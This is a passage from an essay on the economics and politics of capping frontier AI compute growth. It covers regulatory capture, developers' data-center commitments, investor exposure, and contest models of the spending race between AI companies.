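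Even a generous exemption is weak evidence against the entrenchment claim, because the companies it protects are not the ones that threaten the leaders. A startup with $20 million in revenue is more likely to be Anthropic's customer than its competitor. The dangerous rival is a well-funded company with a billion dollars in revenue and a model six months behind, and SB 53 treats that company the same way it treats Anthropic. The same problem affects another argument Amodei made in 2025, that Anthropic would be foolish to damage startups because they are among its best customers. A rule could hurt startups that train competing models while leaving those that buy access to models dependent on Anthropic.

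### Would the leaders gain more than they lose?

Yandle's retrospective describes a company that profited from a limit on output. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land. Timber prices rose sharply, and Weyerhaeuser's profit in the first quarter of 1992 was 81% higher than a year earlier.

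Weyerhaeuser gained because the rules took far more timber away from other suppliers than from Weyerhaeuser. A growth cap would take more compute from the leader than from a smaller rival. In the earlier example of a leader with ten times a follower's training compute, an own-base cap of 1.6 cuts the leader's first-year compute from 40 units to 16, and the follower's from 4 to 1.6. The leader therefore loses 24 units, while the follower loses 2.4. The leader keeps its relative position, but it has to make up for the lost progress through higher prices or lower spending. The argument that the whole industry could profit by spending less is separate, because it doesn't depend on keeping rivals out.

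Higher prices would be hard to sustain if customers could go elsewhere. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the leader's gain shrinks as customers become more sensitive to price, and disappears if they will not accept any increase. Axios reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in blind tests of front-end coding and cost about 40% less. Its developer, Moonshot, planned to publish the model's parameters, so American customers could run it themselves. An American cap would not slow Moonshot, and American leaders would lose customers to it whenever they raised prices.

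The second premise is more convincing for limits that barely constrain the leader. If a chip shortage meant that a leader expected its compute to grow only 1.5-fold a year, it could support a rule capping each developer's growth at 1.6 times its own compute from the year before. The cap would not slow the leader, but it would stop faster-growing followers from overtaking it. Mandatory testing would also add little burden if the leader already did the same kind of testing. Critics therefore have a stronger case against mild rules than against severe ones, although severe rules alarm people more.

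### Does the gain explain the support?

Public statements are weak evidence of motive, because someone who sincerely fears AI and someone who only wants to hold back competitors could make the same speech. Statements people made before they had a business to protect are slightly better evidence. In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei says he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. This makes it unlikely that he invented the worry to protect the company, but he could still favor whichever policies for addressing it suit Anthropic.

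In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues roughly that the concern is genuine but gives way to commercial ambition. Karpf writes that the two "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The observation is fair, but it is evidence of how much Amodei is willing to give up, and a company that sincerely wanted every developer to slow down might still refuse to slow down alone.

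Support from companies that are behind is harder to reconcile with the entrenchment claim. Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf, although xAI had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. The signatories of the employees' letter include the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a much younger developer, though employees sign for themselves and not for their employers. If limits mainly protected the leaders, people at such companies would be helping to keep their own companies out. They may expect a cap that lets them catch up, want relief from the cost of the race, or simply be worried.

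Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* that when he began advising on technology policy, he asked who was lobbying for lighter rules, and the answer was always the largest firms. This also counts against the claim, which would lead one to expect those firms to be the keenest on regulation. Laye still fears capture through "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". His experience suggests that companies can try to prevent a rule and then, once it looks unavoidable, try to bend it in their favor.

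### Can the leaders shape the rule?

AI companies have influence over policy. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, research and civil society, excluding employees of companies that develop general-purpose models. In 15 of 17 interviews, experts said that the industry influences policy by setting the agenda. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10. Wei, Ezell and colleagues consider some industry involvement desirable, partly because governments need technical knowledge that they mostly have to get from the companies.

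However, Stigler also described what keeps influential firms from controlling policy. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received amounts equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest received only 3.8%. Other industries also interfere. Stigler studied the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads wanted to hold back their new competitors. The railroads only partly succeeded, and the limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where long rail journeys meant that trucks posed less of a threat.

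Stigler's phrase "as a rule" now looks too strong, and a retrospective in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, cites it as the prime example of his overclaiming. In AI, the leading advocate of limits has so far failed to obtain any from Congress, and its opponents have included Sacks, who has influence with the president. If a law came close to passing, legislators would hear from chipmakers, cloud providers, startups and labor unions as well as from Anthropic. A leading developer that supported a common ceiling could end up with an own-base cap in the final bill, or the reverse.

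### Capture through weak rules, and concentration without any

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, whereas most people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture have excessive regulation in mind. One interviewee described attempts to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced, and to widen its exemption for open-source models. Others feared exemptions written for particular companies, or a system that left the industry to regulate itself. Most did not think the industry had already captured American policy.

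The interviews took place in January and February 2024, long before pacing became a national issue, and the sample was small, so they cannot show what experts think of a growth cap. They do raise a possibility that the usual accusation leaves out, which is that leading developers could seek a limit too loose to affect them. If they persuaded Congress to allow tenfold growth a year, they would carry on as before and could cite the law to reassure anyone who was worried. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture from companies with something to gain, including the venture capital firm a16z.

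Leaving compute growth uncapped would not guarantee competition either. Wheeler (2026) warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. When companies have borrowed heavily to build and revenue then disappoints, the weaker ones fail, and firms that still have cash can buy their data centers and hire their staff cheaply. Those buyers might not be today's AI leaders. Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend far more on outside investors. A cap could reduce the risk of a bust by slowing the borrowing, or it could trigger one by making half-finished data centers less valuable.

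Amodei thinks that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because better models require more compute. He argues that open-weight models help only somewhat, because power then shifts to whoever has the most chips to run them. Goldstein and Salib instead expect fast followers to keep up indefinitely. If they are right, an own-base cap would destroy competition that would otherwise have lasted. But a cap that left four large developers in place might be no worse for competition than no cap if Amodei is right.

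### Evidence that would tell the motives apart

Yandle lists some signs that bootleggers have influenced a rule: grandfather clauses, tougher requirements for new plants than for old ones, and requirements to use a particular technology instead of achieving a result. His favorite case is a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern states and most environmental groups were delighted with the amendment.

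Each of these signs has a counterpart in a growth cap. The table shows what a leading developer would likely choose under each of three motives.

| Choice in the law | To keep rivals out | To reduce risk | To avoid a real limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of cap | Own-base cap | Common ceiling, or any cap that slows the most capable models | A cap looser than planned growth |
| Exemptions | None, or only for firms far too small to compete | For models well below the frontier | Broad, with loopholes for leaders |
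| Open-weight models | Restrictions even on weak ones | Restrictions on those that are dangerous | None |
| Allowances | Free, according to past use | Any method that keeps the total down | Free and plentiful |
| Enforcement | Inspectors who apply the leader's own methods | A public body that can punish anyone | Voluntary promises |

Anthropic's requests don't all point to the same motive. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June essay that Miller attacked, asks for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold and a government power to block those that present unacceptable risks. It also asks for safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. These requests fit a wish to reduce risk. However, any new company that reached the frontier would also have to have its models tested, and the essay allows private organizations to do the testing if the government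 authorizes and inspects them. Karpf charges that Amodei wants to make the whole industry adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses, which would support the argument that leading developers want limits to keep rivals out.

The August post fits the entrenchment claim worst, because in it Amodei favored leaving room for open-weight models and holding back only the best ones. A leader that lobbied hard for a common ceiling with public enforcement would be asking Congress to take away its lead in compute, which a wish to exclude rivals could not explain. But publishing an essay or a post commits a company to little. It would be stronger evidence against the claim if, once a bill included specific numbers, a leader still supported a common ceiling that would bind it within a year, or opposed an own-base cap that would protect it. Supporting only the own-base cap would strongly favor the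 critics' argument.

### Why the motive does not settle the merits

We can't tell from bootleggers' support for Sunday closing laws whether the laws reduced drunkenness. Wei and colleagues build this point into their definition of capture, which requires both industry influence and a result that goes against the public interest. Under this definition, lobbying for a rule out of greed isn't capture if the rule benefits the public.

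Kahn makes a similar argument with restaurants. Big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, and the rules may somewhat reduce the number of restaurants. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 of them, and diners are better off with the rules. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so losing one might matter much more than losing one restaurant among thousands. The harm to competition therefore deserves more weight in AI, but it must still be compared with the reduction in risk. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) concludes that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses.

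A sincere motive also doesn't determine whether a limit would keep rivals out. If Congress strictly capped each company's compute growth relative to what it already had, entrants would be shut out even if the cap's supporters had acted out of real concern.

A company's motives help predict how long its support for a limit will last. Legislators who rely on that support need to know whether it will continue once the limit starts costing the company money. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they ever get in the company's way.

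## Why data-center commitments give developers reasons to oppose a cap

How much a binding cap would cost a developer depends largely on what it has already agreed to buy. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase and lease agreements worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A company with bills that size has to keep growing to pay them, so it has a reason to fight a law that slows its growth. A cap would reduce what the company can earn from its chips without adding to its bills, and the size of the loss would depend on what else it can do with the chips.

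### How much the companies have committed

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI computing power. OpenAI has $730.4 billion of the total and Anthropic $671.5 billion. If a contract sets only a maximum, the tracker counts that amount, so the companies may end up paying less.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of its share of data-center commitments OpenAI could escape. It has promised about $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft, but most of its contracts have no public cancellation terms. The paperwork it submitted in June for its planned stock market listing is confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Little of this spending appears as debt or construction on OpenAI's own books, since it mostly pays other companies that own the machines. *OpenAI's light balance sheet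 faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt and only $46 million of quarterly capital spending.

OpenAI has so far spent much less than it has promised. Its costs in 2025 totaled $34 billion, against $13 billion of revenue (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026). It also plans to spend more than it has contracted for. In July it told investors it expected to spend $856 billion on compute, up from $600 billion in February (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026). The plan presumably includes the signed contracts, so adding the two would count much of the money twice.

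According to Anthropic's filings, $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in commitments falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The firmest part is $276.2 billion in minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). Anthropic will also pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years for equipment in data centers that partners run for it (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

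Other commitments are less binding. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total is in agreements that include a right to withdraw or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a site. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion because those amounts are not yet fixed. For comparison, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

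Most of the other large companies both buy and sell computing, so one deal can appear in several totals. Amazon's cloud business has a backlog of roughly $578 billion in orders, which includes Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment. Amazon has also signed $165 billion of leases that have not started, and some of that capacity may serve Anthropic, so adding the three figures could count the same capacity three times.

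The table lists the two roles separately. Its entry for Google as a buyer reflects only an intention, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentioned in June.

| Company | As a buyer or builder | As a seller to OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $70.9 billion of computing contracts | about $295 billion |
| Amazon | $165 billion of leases not yet started | about $248 billion |
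| Google | plans to raise $80 billion for AI | at least $121.3 billion |
| SpaceX | owns the largest known AI data center | up to $120.5 billion |
| Meta | $65.2 billion of computing contracts | – |

The middle column leaves out most of what these companies spend building their own data centers, so they have far more at stake than their contracts alone.

### How a contract turns into a loss

Developers order capacity years before they know whether they will need it. Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and may not earn enough to pay if it orders too much. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand were weak. If Anthropic has followed that plan, a mild cap should not bankrupt it, though it could greatly reduce its profits.

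Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are hard to leave. Zinner explained in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the difference if it spends less than the minimum. It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives. A law that stopped Anthropic from training a larger model would not be a breach by Google, so Anthropic would presumably still owe the money.

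Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are much easier to leave. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is running. That is more than double the $15 billion a year in an earlier agreement. But from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Sean calculates that the minimums Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year combined, which is less than the annual spending it could avoid by leaving SpaceX. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another tenant.

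In June 2026, contracts with customers guaranteed Anthropic about $10.8 billion of future revenue, roughly 1% of what it has committed to spend. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, and many customers can leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

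Anthropic therefore needs its sales to keep growing. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is slightly more than four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and payments scheduled after that through 2030 average about $117 billion a year. If a cap delayed Anthropic's next models and customers spent less as a result, it would still owe most of this money. Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money soon, because it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised more through its stock market listing.

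Chips also lose value while unused, so a developer that stores its spare chips until the law allows it to use them can't expect them to still be worth what it paid. By the Epoch AI estimate used earlier, a dollar buys about 49% more AI computing each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 on today's chips should cost about 67 cents on next year's.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute this year and uses half for training and research and half for inference. It has contracted for 300 units next year at a cost of $100 billion, or about $333 million per unit, and plans to keep the same split.

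A cap of 1.6 on training and research limits the firm to 80 units for that work instead of the 150 it planned. The other 70 units cost about $23 billion and will sit idle unless the firm can find customers for them. If it moves them all to inference, it will have 220 units serving customers, 47% more than it planned and 4.4 times what it has this year.

If customers are already waiting for capacity at today's prices, the firm can fill the 70 units and lose little. Otherwise it has to cut prices. Let ε be the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and assume it stays constant. Inference revenue then changes by a factor of

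(220/150)^(1 − 1/ε).

When ε is 1, the price cut offsets the extra sales, so the 70 units add no revenue. When ε is 2, revenue rises by only 21%, even though the firm sells 47% more. Rivals under the same cap would also be trying to sell their spare capacity, which would push prices down further.

The firm's allowance for training and research grows to 128 units in the second year and 205 in the third. The firm could therefore do all the research it had planned, but more than a year late. By then, the same work would cost about 40% less on new chips.

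A cap of 1.6 on all chips would be much worse for the firm. It could use only 160 units for any purpose, leaving 140 idle at a cost of about $47 billion. Selling more to customers would not help, so a developer with large commitments has much more reason to fight this kind of cap than a cap on training and research.

### Could customers use the spare chips?

The even split in the example probably makes the adjustment look easier than it would be for Anthropic. According to Zinner, Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which comes to about $9.0 billion. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, leaving up to 73% of that spending for training, research and other uses.

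Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. This can't be right if its whole compute bill was $9.0 billion, so the figure presumably includes salaries and other research costs. The 73% is an upper limit, since some of the remainder may have gone to free users or other non-research uses. OpenAI's accounts are confidential, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for it.

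If the firm in the example used 73% of its compute for training and research, the same cap would free 102 units of compute, which cost about $34 billion. Using them for inference would give the firm 2.3 times the inference capacity it had planned and nearly seven times what it had the year before.

Anthropic's rapid sales growth is poor evidence that customers would fill its spare chips, even though it makes a sevenfold increase sound possible. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was up 1,300% on a year earlier, but the cost of serving customers rose by only 135%, so customers' compute use grew far less than their spending.

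The prices Anthropic pays are better evidence of a shortage. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which it said "costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. This spending was a main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Another sign of a shortage came in October, when Microsoft told investors that some of the computing it rents from others would arrive later than planned.

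Anthropic's willingness to pay a premium for more chips suggests it had none to spare. But it may have wanted some of them for research, and a cap would remove that demand. Chips are scarce today partly because several developers are bidding for the same ones to train their next models. If a cap applied to all of them at once, many of the bidders would become sellers. A developer that slowed down alone could probably rent out its chips easily, but it might not find tenants if the whole industry slowed down together.

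### When commitments don't lead to opposition

A company owes its minimum payments with or without a cap, so they are a poor measure of what it would lose under one. In the worked example, suppose each unit used for research is worth $400 million to the firm in future profits, and a customer would pay $300 million for it. Moving 70 units from research to customers then costs the firm $7 billion, not $23 billion. Anthropic's $900.9 billion overstates its stake in the same way. A company might also save money if a cap ended a costly race with its rivals.

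A shortage makes existing chips more valuable, and SpaceX has already profited from this by renting computing to Anthropic. A cap on training at xAI would free more chips for SpaceX to rent out, if there were still demand for them. If all developers had the same cap, those behind the leaders and still below it could rent the chips for training. A cap set relative to each developer's own baseline would leave them no room to train on the extra chips.

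A limit on building new chips could even help firms that already have long contracts. Computing would stay scarce, so a firm that had secured its supply at a fixed price would have an advantage over rivals that had to buy at the market price. A firm whose contracts were mostly for chips not yet made would not benefit.

The firm's loss also depends heavily on how much warning the law gives. Suppose Congress announced the cap when the firm had contracted for only 180 of the 300 units. Under a cap on training and research, the firm would need 80 units for that work and 150 for customers, so it would order 50 more and strand none. Under a cap on all chips, it would have 20 units too many, at a cost of about $7 billion instead of $47 billion. But developers keep signing new contracts, so a long debate in Congress might lead them to order more than they need, in the hope that legislators would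 hesitate to strand it.

Enormous commitments do not always make a company hostile to the idea of slowing down, and leaders of companies that have made them have spoken in favor of pacing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' letter. According to Karpf, Altman and Musk both welcomed Amodei's September essay.

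But none of these statements committed anyone to a specific limit, and the companies kept buying compute. OpenAI's planned compute spending rose by more than 40% in the months before Altman's remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out most kinds of pacing unless the whole industry takes part, and expects the company to need even more compute than it has ordered. He also thinks its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. If so, a cap on research compute would limit the activity that is supposed to pay for the contracts. Limits based on what models can do, which Amodei prefers to limits on compute use, may be easier to reconcile with Anthropic's commitments.

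### Investors and lenders

Investors have recently put very large sums into AI companies. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors valued OpenAI, which has yet to go public, at $852 billion in June and reportedly at $1.25 trillion by November, when it raised another $11 billion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Meta, already a public company, sought up to $95 billion from a new share offering in October to pay for AI. People who buy at these prices expect years of rapid growth, and a cap could lose them money even if the company stayed profitable.

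So far the possibility of a cap does not seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic went public two months after Amodei had called for slower progress. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, although US stock indexes were at seven-month lows, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). No bill was close to passing, so investors more likely thought a cap would not happen than that it would do Anthropic little harm. If so, their support would not show how they would react to a bill that set a specific limit.

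Lenders are exposed differently because they don't share in the profits if AI does well. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes one lending deal, in which two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, set out to arrange about $36 billion of debt for a company created to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Lenders would get their money back from Anthropic's rent and whatever the chips were worth at the end of the lease. As of June 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

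A cap would threaten both sources of repayment. Anthropic would still owe the rent but might have less revenue to pay it with, and the chips would fetch less if other developers were selling theirs. The chip designer Broadcom would reportedly protect the senior lenders against part of any fall in the chips' value, but apparently not the holders of the riskiest $4.5 billion of notes. Lenders who foresaw a cap could ask for higher interest or refuse to lend, which would make new data centers more expensive before the cap limited anyone.

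Anthropic's suppliers also lend it money or invest in it. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google can delay part of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon provides its share in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A cap on all chips could keep Anthropic from reaching those milestones, and it would then lose access to Amazon's money while paying for chips it could not use.

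A cap would also affect many people who have never bought shares in an AI company. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on optimism about AI, and that those shares make up a record one-third of Americans' wealth. The 40% figure is loose because it includes companies with large businesses that have little to do with training frontier models, and a cap on training would hardly make those companies worthless. Even so, a 10% fall in those shares would reduce Americans' wealth by about 3%, so legislators would hear from pension savers as well as technology companies.

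Shareholders have more influence over some developers than others. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. Outside investors therefore can't replace Anthropic's leaders for supporting a cap. But they can sell their shares or decline to buy new ones, which would matter because Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion and had raised about $141 billion from investors before it went public.

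## A cap as a way out of a costly spending race

A developer that has already ordered its chips loses money if a law stops it from using them, but before ordering, it may wish that it and all its rivals had to buy less. Much of what each company spends on training only offsets what the others spend, so a limit on everyone could cut their costs without changing their relative positions. The companies could profit from such a limit even if it kept nobody out of the market.

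### Why no company slows down alone

The problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both stay silent than if they both confess. Axios applied the term to AI in July 2026, when the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down by itself.

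Anthropic had made a similar point in an essay in June. It wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", but that it expected to slow down if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nicholas Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examines the essay in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no lab paused.

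### Four equal firms

A contest model shows how much such a race can cost. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If firm i spends x_i, all firms together spend X, and the prize is worth V, the firm's expected gain is

V·x_i/X − x_i

Each firm raises its spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. With n equal firms, this happens when each spends

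x = V·(n − 1)/n²

Suppose four firms compete for a prize of $400 billion in future profits, and each spends 3/16 of the prize, or $75 billion. Each firm has a one in four chance of winning, worth $100 billion on average, which leaves it $25 billion after its spending. Together, the four firms spend $300 billion, or three-quarters of the prize.

If a law limits each firm to $40 billion, all four spend that much. Each still has a one in four chance of winning the $400 billion market, so its expected profit is now $60 billion. The result is the same if the firms instead divide the market in proportion to their spending, because each then gets $100 billion of it.

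The firms can't get this result just by promising to limit their spending. The table shows what one firm can expect to keep if it spends $40 billion or $75 billion.

| This firm spends | Other three spend $40 billion each | Other three spend $75 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | keeps $60 billion | keeps $20 billion |
| $75 billion | keeps $79 billion | keeps $25 billion |

Spending $75 billion leaves a firm with more money in both columns, so every firm does it and each ends up with $25 billion. A firm that broke the promise while the others kept it could do better still by spending about $99 billion, which would leave it with $82 billion and each of the others with $33 billion.

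The table counts only money. If a firm believed that racing ahead would add more than $19 billion to its own expected losses from an AI disaster, it would prefer to limit its spending to $40 billion as long as the others did, and it would need only reliable evidence that they were doing so. Anthropic's statement in June describes a company in this position. A company that cares only about profit would also need to face a penalty for cheating, which is a reason to want a law.

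A slower pace could also make the prize smaller. The firms are better off with the cap as long as the prize stays above $260 billion, because a quarter of that, minus $40 billion, is the $25 billion they would keep without the cap. They therefore lose only if the cap reduces the prize by more than 35%. If the cap only delays the profits, and investors discount future money at 10% a year, it would take a delay of about four and a half years to reduce the prize's value by that much.

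Suppose a fifth firm, just as capable, is outside the cap, perhaps in China. Without a cap, each of the five would spend $64 billion and keep $16 billion. If the cap limits the other four to $40 billion each, the outsider does best by spending about $93 billion. The four capped firms then keep about $23 billion each, more than they would without the cap, but the outsider's chance of winning rises from 20% to 37%. A government that feared the outsider would therefore have more reason to object to the cap than the capped firms would.

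The firms make these gains only if the cap lets them spend less. If each firm had already signed unbreakable contracts for $75 billion of computing, the cap would save it nothing unless it could resell the surplus. Developers with commitments as large as Anthropic's and OpenAI's would therefore gain much less from a sudden cap than from one that took effect as their contracts ran out.

### Why a leader and a follower disagree

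Equal firms all benefit from the same limit, but Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) shows that unequal firms may not. In its model, two lobbyists compete for a government favor in an all-pay auction, where the highest bidder wins and the loser doesn't get its money back. Che and Gale note that the model also suits research and development contests.

Suppose winning is worth 10 to the leader and 5 to the follower, perhaps because the leader already has more customers for a better model. The follower will never spend more than 5, so the leader can be sure of winning by spending 5, for a net gain of 5.

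The leader can sometimes spend less than that, but its spending has to be unpredictable, because otherwise the follower would spend slightly more and win. In equilibrium, the leader picks an amount between 0 and 5 at random, averaging 2.5. The follower spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range, averaging 1.25. Total spending averages 3.75. The leader wins three times in four, so its expected gain is 7.5 − 2.5 = 5. The follower wins one time in four, so its expected gain is 1.25 − 1.25 = 0.

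If a law limits each of them to 2.4, the leader can no longer deter the follower by threatening to outspend it. Both spend 2.4, because spending less would mean certain loss, and each wins half the time. The follower's expected gain is 2.5 − 2.4 = 0.1, slightly better than giving up. The leader's expected gain falls to 5 − 2.4 = 2.6. Total spending rises to 4.8.

The cap of 2.4 was chosen because total spending rises only if the cap is between 1.875 and 2.5. A looser cap changes neither firm's chance of winning nor its average spending, and a tighter one reduces the total. With more firms, a wider range of caps can raise total spending. Suppose winning is worth 4.5 to a third firm. It spends nothing without a cap, but a cap of 1.4 brings it into the contest, and the three firms then spend 4.2 in total. With only two firms, the same cap would have cut the total to 2.8.

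Che and Gale warn that limits on research spending could, in the same way, increase the total and bring innovations sooner, which would defeat the purpose of a cap meant to slow AI down. But the whole increase comes from the follower, whose average spending rises from 1.25 to 2.4, while the leader's falls slightly, from 2.5 to 2.4. Whichever firm spends more spends about 2.9 on average without the cap and 2.4 with it. If the most capable model comes from the firm that spends the most, the cap still slows the frontier, while the follower gets closer to it.

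Whether a cap hurts the leader depends on how far ahead it is. If winning were worth 8 to the follower, the leader's expected gain without a cap would be only 2, because the follower would compete harder. A cap of 2 would raise the leader's expected gain to 3 and the follower's from 0 to 2. A leader with a close rival can therefore want a cap, but a leader that values winning at least twice as much as its rival loses from any cap of this kind.

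The same values of 10 and 5 give a different result if each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The table compares the two contests and also includes a limit based on each firm's past spending.

| Contest and rule | Leader's expected gain | Follower's expected gain | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest spender wins, no cap | 5 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Highest spender wins, cap of 2.4 each | 2.6 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
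| Chances match spending, no cap | 4.4 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Chances match spending, cap of 1 each | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Chances match spending, each may spend half of what it did | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

When each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its spending, the cap of 1 still hurts the leader, but total spending falls. The limit in the last row works like an own-base cap. It preserves the leader's two-to-one advantage, and both firms gain. The follower would prefer the equal limit and the leader would prefer the proportional one, so they could agree that they want a cap and still disagree about its design.

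### Which model is closer to frontier AI

Spending more doesn't guarantee success in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, and DeepSeek matched GPT-4 on a much smaller training budget. In this respect, AI competition is more like a Tullock contest, where spending more only improves the odds of winning, than an all-pay auction, where the highest spender always wins. A cap is less likely to increase total spending in a Tullock contest.

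How far ahead the leaders are depends on the measure. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 2.6 times xAI's total compute and perhaps 1.7 times Anthropic's. Leads in ability are short. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight developers are about six months behind. Erick Erickson, in a column in The Patriot Post, says about four months but cites no measurement. OpenAI and Anthropic look close enough to benefit from a truce, but either could lose from a common ceiling that let a much smaller developer catch up.

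Researchers disagree about whether the winner will take most of the market. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that RAND, a research organization, sees characteristics of a natural monopoly in the market for the large models that other AI products run on. Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly. So far, several companies earn billions of dollars from competing models, which suggests that companies are more likely to divide the market than to lose it to a single winner.

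AI that builds better AI could change this. Amodei writes that it has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. If a lead of a few months could become permanent, being first would be worth far more. The firms would then spend more on the race, so they would save more by agreeing to end it, but each would also gain more by breaking the agreement.

The savings also depend on what the cap doesn't cover. In the example with four equal firms, the cap saves each firm $35 billion. If all four spend this on better data, higher salaries for researchers, advertising or lower prices, each is back to keeping $25 billion, though customers would benefit from the lower prices. Cigarette makers faced the same temptation after Congress banned their television commercials, since they could still advertise in print. A cap on the largest training run leaves more room for such spending than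 a cap on all research compute.

In a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Kaplan and Wettstein (2006) studied limits that a bidder can get around by paying a penalty or spending money less efficiently. They found that such a cap doesn't perversely increase spending. Che and Gale (2006), in their reply, describe the result as a cap with no effect. The leader can still outspend the follower, though less efficiently. A compute cap would probably work partly like this, because a developer at the limit could still buy progress in other ways.

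Drafters would also have to set a limit without knowing how much each company values winning. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap can raise spending in particular cases, but always lowers expected spending when judged before anyone knows how much the competitors value the prize. Higher spending is therefore possible but a poor general prediction. The same paper concludes that the best cap on lobbying is zero. That conclusion can't simply be applied to AI, because training a model produces something useful and lobbying may not.

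### Why the companies cannot simply agree

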